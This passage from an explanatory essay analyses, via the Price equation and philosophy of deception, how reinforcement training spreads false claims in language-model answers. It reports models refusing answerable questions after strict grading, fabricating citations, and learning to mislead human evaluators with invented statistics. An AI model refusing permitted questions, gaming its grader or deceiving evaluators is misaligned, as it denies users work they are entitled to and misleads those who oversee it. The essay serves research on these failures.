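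They expected the algorithm to find different blocks in different strings and splice them together. But when one string completed a block, its high score made it spread quickly through the population, and the zeros elsewhere in the string spread with it. Soon most candidates had the same zeros in the same places, so the algorithm had few versions of the other blocks to try. It needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the string of all ones.

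A much simpler method needed 6,179. It keeps a single string, flips one random bit at a time, and accepts the flip unless the score goes down. Flips in unfinished blocks leave the score unchanged, so this method keeps trying new combinations there, and a finished block doesn't freeze the rest of the string. (Two other kinds of hill climbing, which search more systematically, never found the solution within 256,000 evaluations.)

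In a later version of the problem, Mitchell and colleagues put 24 irrelevant bits between neighboring blocks, used a population of 2,000, and made the score rise in small steps so that a good string took over more slowly. Hitchhiking fell considerably, but we can't tell how much each change contributed because they made all three together. The irrelevant bits act like distance on a chromosome, giving splicing more places to separate a good block from its neighbors.

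In *The Cooperative Royal Road*, Ochoa, Lutton and Burke evolved parts of the string in separate populations. They scored each candidate part by combining it with the current best version of every other part. This method found the solution about twice as fast as an ordinary genetic algorithm on the original problem, and three times as fast on a variant with bonus points for certain pairs of blocks. Candidates for the same part were scored with the same surrounding parts, so none could win because of its neighbors. Likewise, the expected push on an ignored date is zero because both years compete after the same text.

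### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the equation for language models, with prompts and their responses in place of organisms.

Let $s(x,y)$ be a number that measures some trait of response $y$ to prompt $x$. It could be 1 if the response contains a false date and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T$ is the average of $s$ over everything the model might write, which in this case is the share of responses with a false date. An update changes the probability of each response, and

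$$\omega(x,y)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{old}}(x,y)}$$

is the factor by which it does so. A response with $\omega = 1.1$ has become 10 percent more likely. Because the new probabilities also add up to 1, the average of $\omega$ over the old model's responses is 1.

Multiplying by $\omega$ turns an average over the old model's responses into an average over the new model's. The new trait level is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\omega\, s_{\text{new}}]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average under the old model. The score has a subscript because the trait value of one and the same response may also change. With $\Delta s = s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}$, the change in the trait level is

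$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega\, s_{\text{old}}]-\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{old}}]+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The average of $\omega$ is 1, so the first two terms are a covariance:

$$\Delta T=\underbrace{\text{Cov}(\omega,\,s_{\text{old}})}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

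The transmission term is zero for any property of the text. For example, an answer that dates the opening to 1899 contains a false date whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can be nonzero for internal properties, such as how strongly a response activates part of the network, because training can change how the network processes the same words.

So a false claim becomes more common exactly when training raises the probability of responses containing it by more than the average. The derivation requires no assumptions about rewards, algorithms or causes. It holds for any change from one set of probabilities to another, provided the new model can't write anything that the old one couldn't.

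### The tower again

Suppose the model gives a detailed answer to the Eiffel Tower question half the time and a brief answer the other half. The detailed answers explain the effect correctly 80 percent of the time. They always include the opening year, which is wrong 30 percent of the time. The brief answers explain the effect correctly 40 percent of the time and never include a year. The grader gives 1 for a correct explanation and 0 otherwise, ignoring the year, so the average reward is 0.6.

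For simplicity, suppose also that one round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by 1 + (its average reward − 0.6)/2.

| | Detailed answers | Brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share before the update | 50% | 50% |
| Average reward | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share with a wrong date | 30% | 0% |
| Average $\omega$ | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Share after the update | 55% | 45% |

Before the update, 15 percent of all answers contain a wrong date. The covariance is

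$$0.5\times1.1\times0.3+0.5\times0.9\times0-1\times0.15=0.015$$

and the share rises to 16.5 percent. The grader never looked at a date.

This fits with the zero expected push on an ignored token. Among detailed answers, 30 percent have a wrong date both before and after the update. Right explanations do become more common among them, but the date is unrelated to the explanation once the answer is detailed. The model has only become more likely to start a detailed answer, the only kind in which it gives a date.

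The covariance splits along the same line. If $h$ is the opening that settles which kind of answer follows, and a bar marks the average over all answers that start with $h$, then

$$\text{Cov}(\omega,s)=\text{Cov}\big(\bar\omega(h),\,\bar s(h)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(\omega,s\mid h)\big]$$

The second term compares answers with the same opening, and for an ignored date it is zero on average, so the entire 1.5 points comes from the first term, which compares openings. The same can happen with any earlier choice, such as a confident tone, a decision to add some history, or a preference for exact years over "in the 1880s".

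This kind of co-occurrence can make a false claim only as common overall as it already is in the favored kind of answer. If training continues until every answer is detailed, 30 percent of all answers will contain a wrong date, twice as many as at the start. Any further increase would have to come from random drift or some other cause.

The effect can also go the other way. If detailed answers had a wrong date in 10 percent of cases and brief ones in 30 percent, the same update would lower the overall share from 20 to 19 percent, although the grader still ignores dates. A model that knows a subject well may give both better explanations and better dates, and rewarding the explanations would then also reduce the false dates. The direction depends on how errors and quality correlate in the model's own answers, which needs to be measured.

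The comparison has to be between answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so $\omega$ averages 1 for every prompt separately. If the model makes many errors about architecture and also earns high rewards on architecture prompts, that overlap alone does not make the errors more common.

### When the false claim comes first

So far we have assumed that the date cannot influence the explanation. This is true if the date comes after the explanation, because the model has already written the part that the grader scores. But a date in the opening words can influence the explanation, because the model generates each word based on the text before it.

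Suppose every answer begins "The tower, which opened in", and the model continues with the false date 1899 in 30 percent of cases and the true date 1889 in the rest. It gives a correct explanation 60 percent of the time after 1899, but only 50 percent of the time after 1889. The average reward is then $0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.5=0.53$. By the formula for the average push, the raw score of 1899 rises by $\eta\times0.3\times(0.6-0.53)$, or $0.021\eta$ per sample, and the raw score of 1889 falls by the same amount. Among answers with identical openings, the false date now becomes more likely and the true date less likely, and the false date's share keeps growing past 30 percent.

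A false year could lead to a better explanation because a language model continues in the style of what it has already written. An invented detail, such as a measurement that some engineers supposedly took in 1899, could steer it toward a technical explanation that a grader likes. A false claim could just as well lead the model into a wrong explanation, and then training would make the claim rarer. That seems the more likely outcome when the later reasoning relies on the claim. For a decorative aside, the difference in practice is probably much smaller than 60 versus 50 percent, and its direction is hard to guess.

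### Three experiments

Soubki and colleagues first tested their equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, which was small enough to calculate everything exactly. Each response had a random quality that set its chance of earning a reward, and some responses also had a trait that the reward ignored. They varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality and how common it was at the start, and trained with GRPO for 2,000 updates. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. The sum of the covariances matched the trait level at every point.

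That match was guaranteed, because the equation is an identity and nothing here needed estimating. The more informative result is the trait's rise and fall, which shows that an ordinary GRPO update, with its group averages and small samples, moves an unrewarded trait in the direction of its correlation with reward.

**Following hints.** The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, such as $(36+22)\times6$ with four options. The prompt included a hint like "Another person suggested D." The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the training condition, and a control condition had no hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each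 question.

To measure how much the model relied on hints, Soubki and colleagues showed it 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. They counted how often it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option, and subtracted how often it chose the same option when the hint suggested another one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

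| Accuracy of hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

In each condition, the covariances estimated from sampled responses added up to within 0.016 of the measured change, on average over the runs. The models trained without hints learned the arithmetic, answering 99 percent of the test questions correctly when no hint was shown.

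Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiking trait as one that the reward does not explicitly target but that training amplifies or suppresses. Hint-following meets this definition, but copying hints could itself increase the reward. With four options, copying a hint that is right 10 percent of the time earns less than guessing, copying one that is right 25 percent of the time earns the same, and copying one that is right 50 percent of the time earns twice as much. The habit appeared only in the conditions where copying earned more than guessing, as one would expect if copying was a means to the reward. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms, there was selection for copying.

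Following a *wrong* hint, however, never earned a reward in training. It also never occurred in the same response as something that did, because the reward depended only on the chosen option. The model learned to copy hints on questions where they were right, and the habit carried over to questions where they were wrong. This happened through shared parameters, whereas in the Eiffel Tower example the wrong date and the right explanation are in the same answer. The Price equation covers both effects because $\omega$ includes every change in a response's probability, whatever caused it. A good match between the covariance and the measured change therefore doesn't show which effect caused the change.

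The experiment also shows how such a habit can become permanent. Once a model copies every hint, all eight responses to a question choose the same option and receive the same reward. Their advantages are all zero, so the update doesn't push the model back toward arithmetic, even though the control runs show that arithmetic would have earned more.

**Internal features.** The third experiment trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base with GRPO on GSM8K, a school math benchmark. The traits were features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler patterns. Soubki and colleagues chose 15 of the 32,768 features at one layer: five whose activity correlated positively with correct answers before training, five with a negative correlation and five with almost none. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, so that a given text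 always produced the same feature values, which made the transmission term zero.

Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, but the share of correct answers in training kept rising, from 16 to 63 percent over the run. The features with almost no initial correlation mostly stayed near their starting level. For the ten correlated features, the covariance estimates and the separately measured changes had a correlation of 0.98, with a slope of 1.02.

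These two numbers are close to 1 because the equation is true by definition, so they don't support any particular account of why the features changed. They do show that 512 sampled responses per update are enough to estimate the equation's terms in a real language model. The link between a feature's initial correlation with reward and the direction in which it later changes is more informative. But an internal feature that goes with correct answers may well help the model produce them, so this experiment doesn't isolate features that merely accompany correct answers either.

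When Soubki and colleagues repeated the training with all layers free to change, the transmission term became important for some features. Its average size was 55 percent of the average observed change for the five positively correlated features, compared with 2 percent for the negatively correlated ones. One feature became less active over the first three updates even though selection favored responses that activated it, because the same responses now activated it less. Anyone who tracks an internal sign of dishonesty during training would have to allow for this kind of shift, which doesn't affect counts of false statements in the text.

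Only one of the three experiments, the one with the artificial policy, had a trait that could not affect the reward, and in that experiment Soubki and colleagues built in the trait's correlation with quality. None of the experiments counted false statements that appeared alongside rewarded content.

### Accounting and forecasting

Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as accounting for changes, not forecasting them. The factor $\omega$ compares the model before and after an update, so it can't be calculated until after the update. Predicting further ahead would also require a rule for how the covariance changes. In the Eiffel Tower example, the covariance shrinks to zero as brief answers disappear, but finding this out would require a calculation that tracks both kinds of answer.

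If we assume, as in the example, that small updates change each response's probability in proportion to its reward, we can forecast their effect. The reward then replaces $\omega$, and we can calculate the covariance from the current model's samples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They edited a reward model, for example by raising or lowering its preference for headings, and predicted how a policy would change. Their prediction for each text feature was proportional to the covariance between that feature and the change in reward, among responses to the same prompt.

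They fixed their predictions before doing 54 training runs from six starting policies. Where the predicted direction was the same for all six policies, it was right in all 20 cases. After 200 updates, the predictions accounted for 82 percent of the changes in headings, list markers and length, with one scaling factor fitted for each feature.

Wang and colleagues also predicted changes in what they call rent, the gap between the score from the reward model used in training and the score from two stronger ones. This measure is more relevant to unnoticed errors because it requires no list of the features that the policy might exploit. Between updates 20 and 30, the predicted ranking of changes to the reward model closely matched the observed ranking (rank correlation 0.94). By updates 160 to 200, the predicted order was largely reversed (−0.77). When they instead replaced the reward model with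 one of three better ones, the predicted order held to the end.

So the covariance can predict a good deal over a limited stretch of training, at least for formatting and length in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The same calculation would work for false claims. A developer could sample several responses to each prompt, count the false statements in each, and check whether responses with more of them score higher. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

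### Where the genetic comparison fails

A mutation spreads only through its carriers' descendants, but updating a language model on one answer also changes the probability of answers that are not copies of it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for training that resembles those of population biology, except that each response's growth depends on the rewards of all the others, with a separate weight for every pair.

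Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on tasks where a simulated user left out information that the model had to ask for. Afterwards the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection had to add penalties to reduce them. Unlike a neighboring gene, a habit can therefore spread to situations where it never occurred alongside anything that earned a reward.

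The other difference makes hitchhiking weaker in language models than in genes. Two neighboring variants are parts of one molecule, so copying one copies the other. Training adjusts probabilities instead of copying answers, and the model samples every token again the next time the question comes up.

In Maynard Smith and Haigh's model, one chance pairing was enough for $a$ to spread. The favored mutation arose once, next to $a$, and without recombination all its later carriers would have had $a$ as well. Suppose the first good explanation of the tower's growth happens to come with the false date 1899. The update makes both more likely, but when the model next writes a good explanation, it gives 1899 with a probability of 30 percent or slightly more, and 1889 in most other cases. The answers with 1889 earn the same reward, which makes that date more likely. The effect of the chance pairing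 therefore fades unless the model keeps producing the false date and the good explanation together, either because the same earlier text leads to both or because the false date itself helps to bring about the good explanation.

How closely a false claim and the good content around it stay together depends on how predictable the model is. If the model wrote 1899 in 99 percent of its detailed answers, choosing a detailed opening would almost amount to choosing the false date, much as genes on a chromosome without recombination are inherited together. The artificial policy in the first experiment was an extreme case because each response either always had the trait or never had it. Real models may move in that direction during training. Park and colleagues' model came to favor a single token at more and more positions, which leaves fewer places where a good answer and a false claim can separate.

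## Was the falsehood selected for, or only carried along?

In the Eiffel Tower example, false dates became more common along with detailed answers, although the dates did not affect the grader's score. If the model invents a survey in which engineers measured the tower's growth in 1901, and the grader gives a higher score because it mistakes the survey for a real one, that false claim also becomes more common. The covariance in the Price equation is positive in both cases. But the two cases need different remedies, because an algorithm that rewarded only the words that raised the score would stop rewarding the false date and would reward the invented survey even more.

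### The sorting toy

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober uses a toy to explain the difference between being selected for and being carried along. Discs with holes in them sit one above another in a closed cylinder, and the holes get smaller toward the bottom. When someone shakes the cylinder, balls of different sizes fall until they reach a disc whose holes are too small for them. Balls of the same size have the same color, and only the smallest are green, so all the green balls end up at the bottom because of their size.

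There was selection *of* green balls because they reached the bottom, but selection *for* small size because that is what got them there. A small red ball would have fallen just as far, and a large green one would have stayed at the top. *From Toys to Games* applies the toy to organisms whose linked traits evolve together, although perhaps only one of those traits helped the organisms survive and reproduce.

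A positive covariance between false dates and rising probability shows selection of false dates, but it can't show selection for them, which would mean that the dates themselves helped earn the reward. The covariance would be just as positive if the dates merely appeared in the same answers as the explanations that earned it.

### Deception without intention

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the *selected-effects* account of function, in which a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait persisted. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so only pumping is its function. Justin Garson extended the account to learning. In his version, it is enough that some members of a population persist at the expense of others because of what they do, as some connections between neurons do when a brain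 keeps them and loses others. In reinforcement learning, the competitors are the different things a model might write at the same point.

This lets us ask whether a false claim is deceptive without asking what a language model intends. Biologists have long needed a way to do the same. For example, female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond, but nobody supposes that they plan this.

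The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki (2005) call a signal deceptive if the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal were true, but it isn't true. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2010) starts from probabilities. The information that a signal carries about a state of the world is

$$I=\log_2\frac{P(\text{state}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{state})}$$

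If a reader gives the true date, 1889, a probability of 0.5 before reading the answer and 0.1 afterwards, the answer carries about −2.3 bits of information in favor of that date. Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises that of any other. Such a signal is also deception if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

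Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, keep the general idea but argue that this measure of misinformation is too broad. For example, the statement that the tower opened between 1887 and 1889 is true and helpful, but it raises the probability of the wrong year, 1887. Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, objects that Skyrms's definition even covers some cases where the sender and receiver cooperate perfectly. For Fallis and Lewis, a signal is deceptive if it misleads receivers and the sender benefits from misleading them. The benefit matters because it leads a mechanism such as natural selection to reinforce the signal, so the receiver's mistake is not an accident.

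Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, build that mechanism into their definition. A state or behavior is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone, or of keeping information from them, and succeeds. That function can come from an intention or from a history of selection. They drop the requirement that the deceiver benefit, because people also tell lies that leave them worse off, such as a white lie that helps only the listener. A later paper, *Deception as Mimicry*, defends and refines this theory.

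| Definition | Must the sender benefit? | Must the receiver lose? | Must misleading the receiver have helped to maintain the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcy and Nowicki | Yes | No | No |
| Skyrms | Yes | Yes | No, but the sender must send it systematically |
| Fallis and Lewis | Yes, from the misleading | No | No, but they expect the benefit to reinforce it |
| Artiga and Paternotte | No | No | Yes, unless an intention supplies the function |

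Artiga and Paternotte's definition is the easiest to apply to training. It's unclear what it would mean for a language model to benefit, but we could treat a rise in a response's probability as the counterpart of a benefit. Experiments can show whether misleading the grader caused that rise during training.

### Three kinds of false claim

**The date that the grader ignores** is an error under all four definitions. It may mislead a user, but it didn't spread because it misleads. Artiga and Paternotte make the same point about capuchin monkeys. A monkey that wrongly believes a predator is near misleads the others when it gives an alarm call, but alarm calls persist because they are often right. Artiga and Paternotte also imagine a mutation that makes part of a population misuse a signal all at once, and they compare it to a collective error. A false date that becomes common through chance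 drift fits that description.

**The invented survey** is different because the grader's false belief raised the score, which makes the survey deceptive on Artiga and Paternotte's definition. But a real survey would presumably have impressed the grader just as much, so the falsity may seem to have been only carried along, like the color of the balls.

Whether the falsehood was selected for depends on which habit we ask about. A *Photinus* male responds the same way to a real *Photinus* female and to a *Photuris* female imitating her flash. The imitator's flash still has the function of misleading him, because a *Photuris* female can't send a true version of it. Likewise, if a model has no real survey to cite, inventing one raises the score only by misleading the grader. But if the model has a general habit of citing surveys, and most of them are real, the function of that habit is to make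 explanations look well supported, and the invented surveys are a by-product.

**The guess** can be rewarded even if the grader never mistakes a wrong answer for a right one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers graders that give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average, and "I don't know" always scores 0. So abstaining never scores better on average than guessing, however unsure the model is.

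Their argument is mainly about the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. But the same arithmetic applies to a training reward. Suppose a model guesses on half of a set of obscure questions and is right in 20 percent of its guesses. It then answers 10 percent of the questions correctly and 40 percent incorrectly. A guess earns 0.2 on average and abstaining earns 0, so training makes guessing more likely. If the model ends up guessing on every question with the same accuracy, it answers 80 percent of them incorrectly.

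None of those wrong answers earned a reward. When the model guesses, each wrong answer does worse than the right one, so training selects against the wrong answer even though it selects for guessing. Wrong answers become more common because the model can learn to guess on questions whose answers it has no way of learning.

A different scoring rule changes this. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining earns 0, a guess has a positive expected score only if

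$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, if } p>t$$

With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs three points, and the guesses above would lose 2.2 points on average.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, tests what happens when the question states the scoring rule. Four leading models of the time answered factual questions. A safeguard made each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty for a wrong answer, including zero, where it selected the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty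 was three or nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Do graders reward convincing falsehoods?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this with 7-billion-parameter models. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and could consult the passage. In another, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The training reward came from reward models in the question task and from the two simplest available tests in the programming task.

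Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work more often. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0 percent of the wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent after it when the reward model was trained on judgments of such arguments. When the reward model was trained on general chat preferences, the share rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. For programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

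The models invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, their invented evidence was more convincing. One trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. For the questions, this reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the argument did not affect it. The arguments generally did not become convincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". This comparison is good evidence that the flawed rewards selected for convincing arguments. It doesn't show that they selected for the invented evidence in particular, because the trained models also quoted real passages selectively, and evaluators judged each argument as a whole.

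In the more recent *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8 percent before post-training to 56.7 percent after it. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in post-trained models but not in base models. Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model whose only inputs were surface features of citations, not whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained output 86 percent of the time, mostly because that output contained more citations.

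This shows that a careless grader would favor the models that fabricate more, but not that a real training reward caused the fabrication, which Naboulsi calls possible but unproven. Models that have learned to follow instructions might also produce citations simply because someone asked for them. Fabrication also did not rise most where Naboulsi had predicted it would.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for abstaining. One grader, a language model of similar size, accepted 70 to 80 percent of the answers the models gave before training, many of them wrong. A Llama model trained with this grader gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for one trained with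 the answer key.

But the model had mostly memorized particular wrong answers to particular questions, rather than becoming generally better at fooling its grader. On training questions, the grader used to train the model accepted its wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other graders did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, and the model kept answering where it should have abstained. The form of the rewarded answers did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

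This fits Wen and colleagues' results better than it first seems to. A short factual answer leaves little room for persuasion, while a confident tone or a plausible statistic can support almost any argument. If so, selection is most likely to spread falsehoods that are part of a rewarded style.

### The swap test

Sober's distinction suggests a direct test, which is to replace a false claim in a well-scored answer with a true one of equal length and style, grade the answer again and compare the scores. In the Eiffel Tower answer, this means changing 1899 to 1889 and leaving everything else alone.

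Swapping the invented survey for a real one isn't enough. If a real survey raises the score just as much, the score stays the same, as it does when the swap changes a date that has no effect on the score. The test therefore needs a third version, with neutral text of equal length in place of the claim.

| Score with a true claim instead | Score with neutral text instead | What the grader rewards |
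|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Nothing about the claim, which was only carried along |
| Same | Lower | A claim of this kind, whether true or false |
| Lower | Lower | The false content in particular |
| Higher | Any | The true claim over the false one |

The third row could describe a grader that believes the tower opened in 1899. Such a grader would reward the claim for matching its belief rather than for being false, which would be a strange thing to reward. The distinction makes little practical difference, because the model can't earn the same score with the truth.

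In the second row, the grader may treat the claim as true or may only count citations. One can test which by telling the grader that the claim is false and asking it to score the same answer again. If the score falls to or below that of the neutral version, the reward depended on misleading the grader. Naboulsi's preference model would fall into the second row by construction, since it cannot distinguish a real citation from a fake one with the same surface features.

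When replacing a false claim with a true one to see how the score changes, it is better to start with false claims the model wrote during training and take the true replacements from its other answers to the same prompt. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had more trouble with errors that language models made naturally than with errors they were told to make, so a planted falsehood could make a grader look better at detecting errors than it is. Replacing one false claim with another would also show how much the score changes for reasons unrelated to truth.

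Grading an edited answer measures only the claim's direct effect on the grader. An early claim can also affect the reward by leading the model to write a better or worse explanation. To include this effect, one would have the model write many new continuations after each version of the claim and compare their average rewards. That comparison estimates the difference in $Q$ between the two claims, which determines which one the average update favors.

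The swap test would not detect selection for guessing if it were applied to one answer at a time. Under right-or-wrong grading, replacing a wrong guess with the right answer raises the score from 0 to 1, and replacing it with "I don't know" leaves the score at 0, but neither result shows why the model guesses. The advantage of guessing appears only in the average score over many questions, including those where the guess was right.

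None of these studies ran the full comparison, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) came close. It measured how a reward for factual accuracy changed as true but irrelevant claims were added to biographies. That reward depends mainly on the number of claims and how many are supported, so a true claim that doesn't address the question counts as much as one that does. A model can exploit this by padding its answers with irrelevant facts. Replacing true claims in the same biographies with false ones would take little extra work.

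### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued, most fully in a 2010 book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, that natural selection can't distinguish between two traits that always occur together. If every small ball is green and every green ball is small, the record of which balls reached the bottom fits both selection for size and selection for color. The claim that size mattered depends on what would have happened to a small red ball, and there never was one. A breeder can settle the matter by having one trait in mind, but natural selection has no mind, and Fodor denied that there are general laws about which traits succeed that could settle it instead. He concluded that there may be no fact about which of the two traits was selected for.

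The usual reply is that causes determine which trait was selected for, even if nobody ever drops a red ball. The holes in the discs stop balls because of the balls' size. For organisms, the cause can be hard to establish because the environment in which a trait spread may have disappeared long ago. In reinforcement learning, the grader corresponds to the discs, and a developer usually still has it. A reward model will score any text, including answers that never occurred in training. Human graders resemble Fodor's breeder, although they may not know what influenced them.

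Developers can also change the grader and train again, as Yue and Vance did. Their training set of 750 questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that the Llama model answered correctly before training. In one experiment, they set the grader's verdicts on these twelve answers by hand and kept everything else fixed. After training with all twelve accepted, the model refused to answer 5 percent of the new questions about former states that it had previously got right. With all twelve rejected, it refused 90 percent, so the verdicts on those answers caused the refusals.

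Examining the grader shows which property it rewarded, but Fodor's problem still applies to the model, which may have learned a different property that went with the rewarded one in the training data. Yue and Vance's strict graders rejected any answer whose estimated probability of being correct fell below a high threshold. One of them rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving it a probability of 0.96. Answers to questions about former states often fell below the threshold, and the model learned to refuse such questions. As a result, Llama models refused 62 to 95 percent of the questions about former states' capitals whose answers their own graders would have accepted.

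A swap test on the grader therefore needs to be paired with a test of the trained model. If a grader rewards exact figures because they are usually right, the model may learn to give exact figures whether or not it knows them. Testing the model on questions where an exact figure is likely to be wrong and a rough one right would show whether it has learned to be exact or to be accurate.

### When a bystander begins to earn reward

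A trait can acquire a function after it first appears. Feathers, for example, regulated body temperature before they aided flight. Artiga and Paternotte adopt the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that a trait's function is the effect that explains its *recent* maintenance. On this view, a false claim can at first be only carried along with the rest of the answer and become deceptive later.

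Suppose a developer first trains a model with a grader that ignores dates, and false opening years become more common as the model's answers get more detailed. The developer then switches to a reward model that prefers exact years but can't tell true ones from false ones. From then on, the years themselves earn reward, even though the switch doesn't immediately change the model's answers. Replacing a date with neutral text would have made no difference to the old grader's score, but it would lower the new one's. A swap test therefore has to use the current grader and the model's current answers.

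The reverse can also happen if the developer corrects the reward model so that it ignores dates again. False dates then no longer gain reward by misleading the grader, but they don't disappear, because training on average makes an ignored date neither more nor less likely. To remove them, the developer would have to penalize them before the model writes the same false date in every answer. After that, GRPO would have no difference between answers to act on, as with the copied hints.

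## How often are false statements rewarded, and does training multiply them?

Whether training spreads false claims that the grader ignores depends largely on how common they are in high-scoring answers compared with low-scoring ones. Several groups have counted false statements in models' answers, and some counted again after training. Most of this work concerns outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer.

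### Wrong steps in correct solutions

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems from a training set, written by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They divided each solution into steps and had another language model judge every step. Their results cover 997 solutions.

| Final answer | Solutions | Solutions with a wrong step | Right steps | Wrong steps |
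|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 388 | 194 | 1,578 | 350 |
| Incorrect | 609 | 591 | 1,622 | 1,630 |

Half of the solutions with a correct answer contained at least one wrong step. An outcome reward would reinforce all 350 wrong steps, 18.2 percent of the steps in those solutions. It would also penalize the 1,622 right steps in the failed solutions, 49.9 percent of the steps there.

The 18.2 percent is the share of rewarded steps that are wrong. The average effect of training depends instead on how often wrong steps are rewarded compared with right ones. Of the 1,980 wrong steps in the table, 18 percent were in solutions with a correct answer, compared with 49 percent of the 3,200 right steps. (The two 18 percent figures match by coincidence.) In terms of the Price equation, being wrong had a negative covariance with reward. If the same were true among solutions to a single problem, training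 would make wrong steps rarer on average, even while it reinforced hundreds of them.

The audit has only one solution per problem, so it can't show whether this is true there. A model makes more mistakes on hard problems and also fails them more often, so difficulty alone could produce the overall pattern.

The solutions averaged about five steps, so a step often contains several calculations, and a single mistake makes the whole step wrong. The instructions also told the judge to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that correctly builds on an earlier mistake counts as right. This rule makes sense for finding where an error starts, but it means that many of the "right" steps in failed solutions may be useless.

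The judge found no wrong step in 18 of the failed solutions. A solution with no wrong steps should reach the correct answer, so the judge probably missed an error in most of these, unless they broke off early or gave the answer in the wrong format.

The share of correct answers that come from flawed solutions probably also varies with the problems. On 30 problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, the same model gave only four correct answers, and the judge found no wrong step in any of those four solutions. Four solutions are too few to conclude much from, but a flawed solution should be less likely to reach the right answer when a problem needs many steps and has hundreds of possible answers.

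### Small errors in most responses

A false claim usually takes up far less text than one of these steps. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *BALTO* for *unfaithful statements*, those that the source text given to the model contradicts or does not support. They sampled eight responses from Qwen3-8B to each question in FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions that the model must answer from numerical evidence.

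On average, 2.77 percent of the tokens in a response were unfaithful, and the median was 1.87 percent. But 94.7 percent of the groups of eight responses contained at least one response with unfaithful tokens, and groups with at least five such responses accounted for 76.6 percent of all the errors. In the main evaluation on the same set, only 34.6 percent of the untrained model's responses contained no unfaithful statements.

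A grader that scores only clarity would therefore have very many opportunities to reward false statements. But less clear responses would contain false statements about as often as clearer ones, so these measurements don't show that training would make false statements more common overall.

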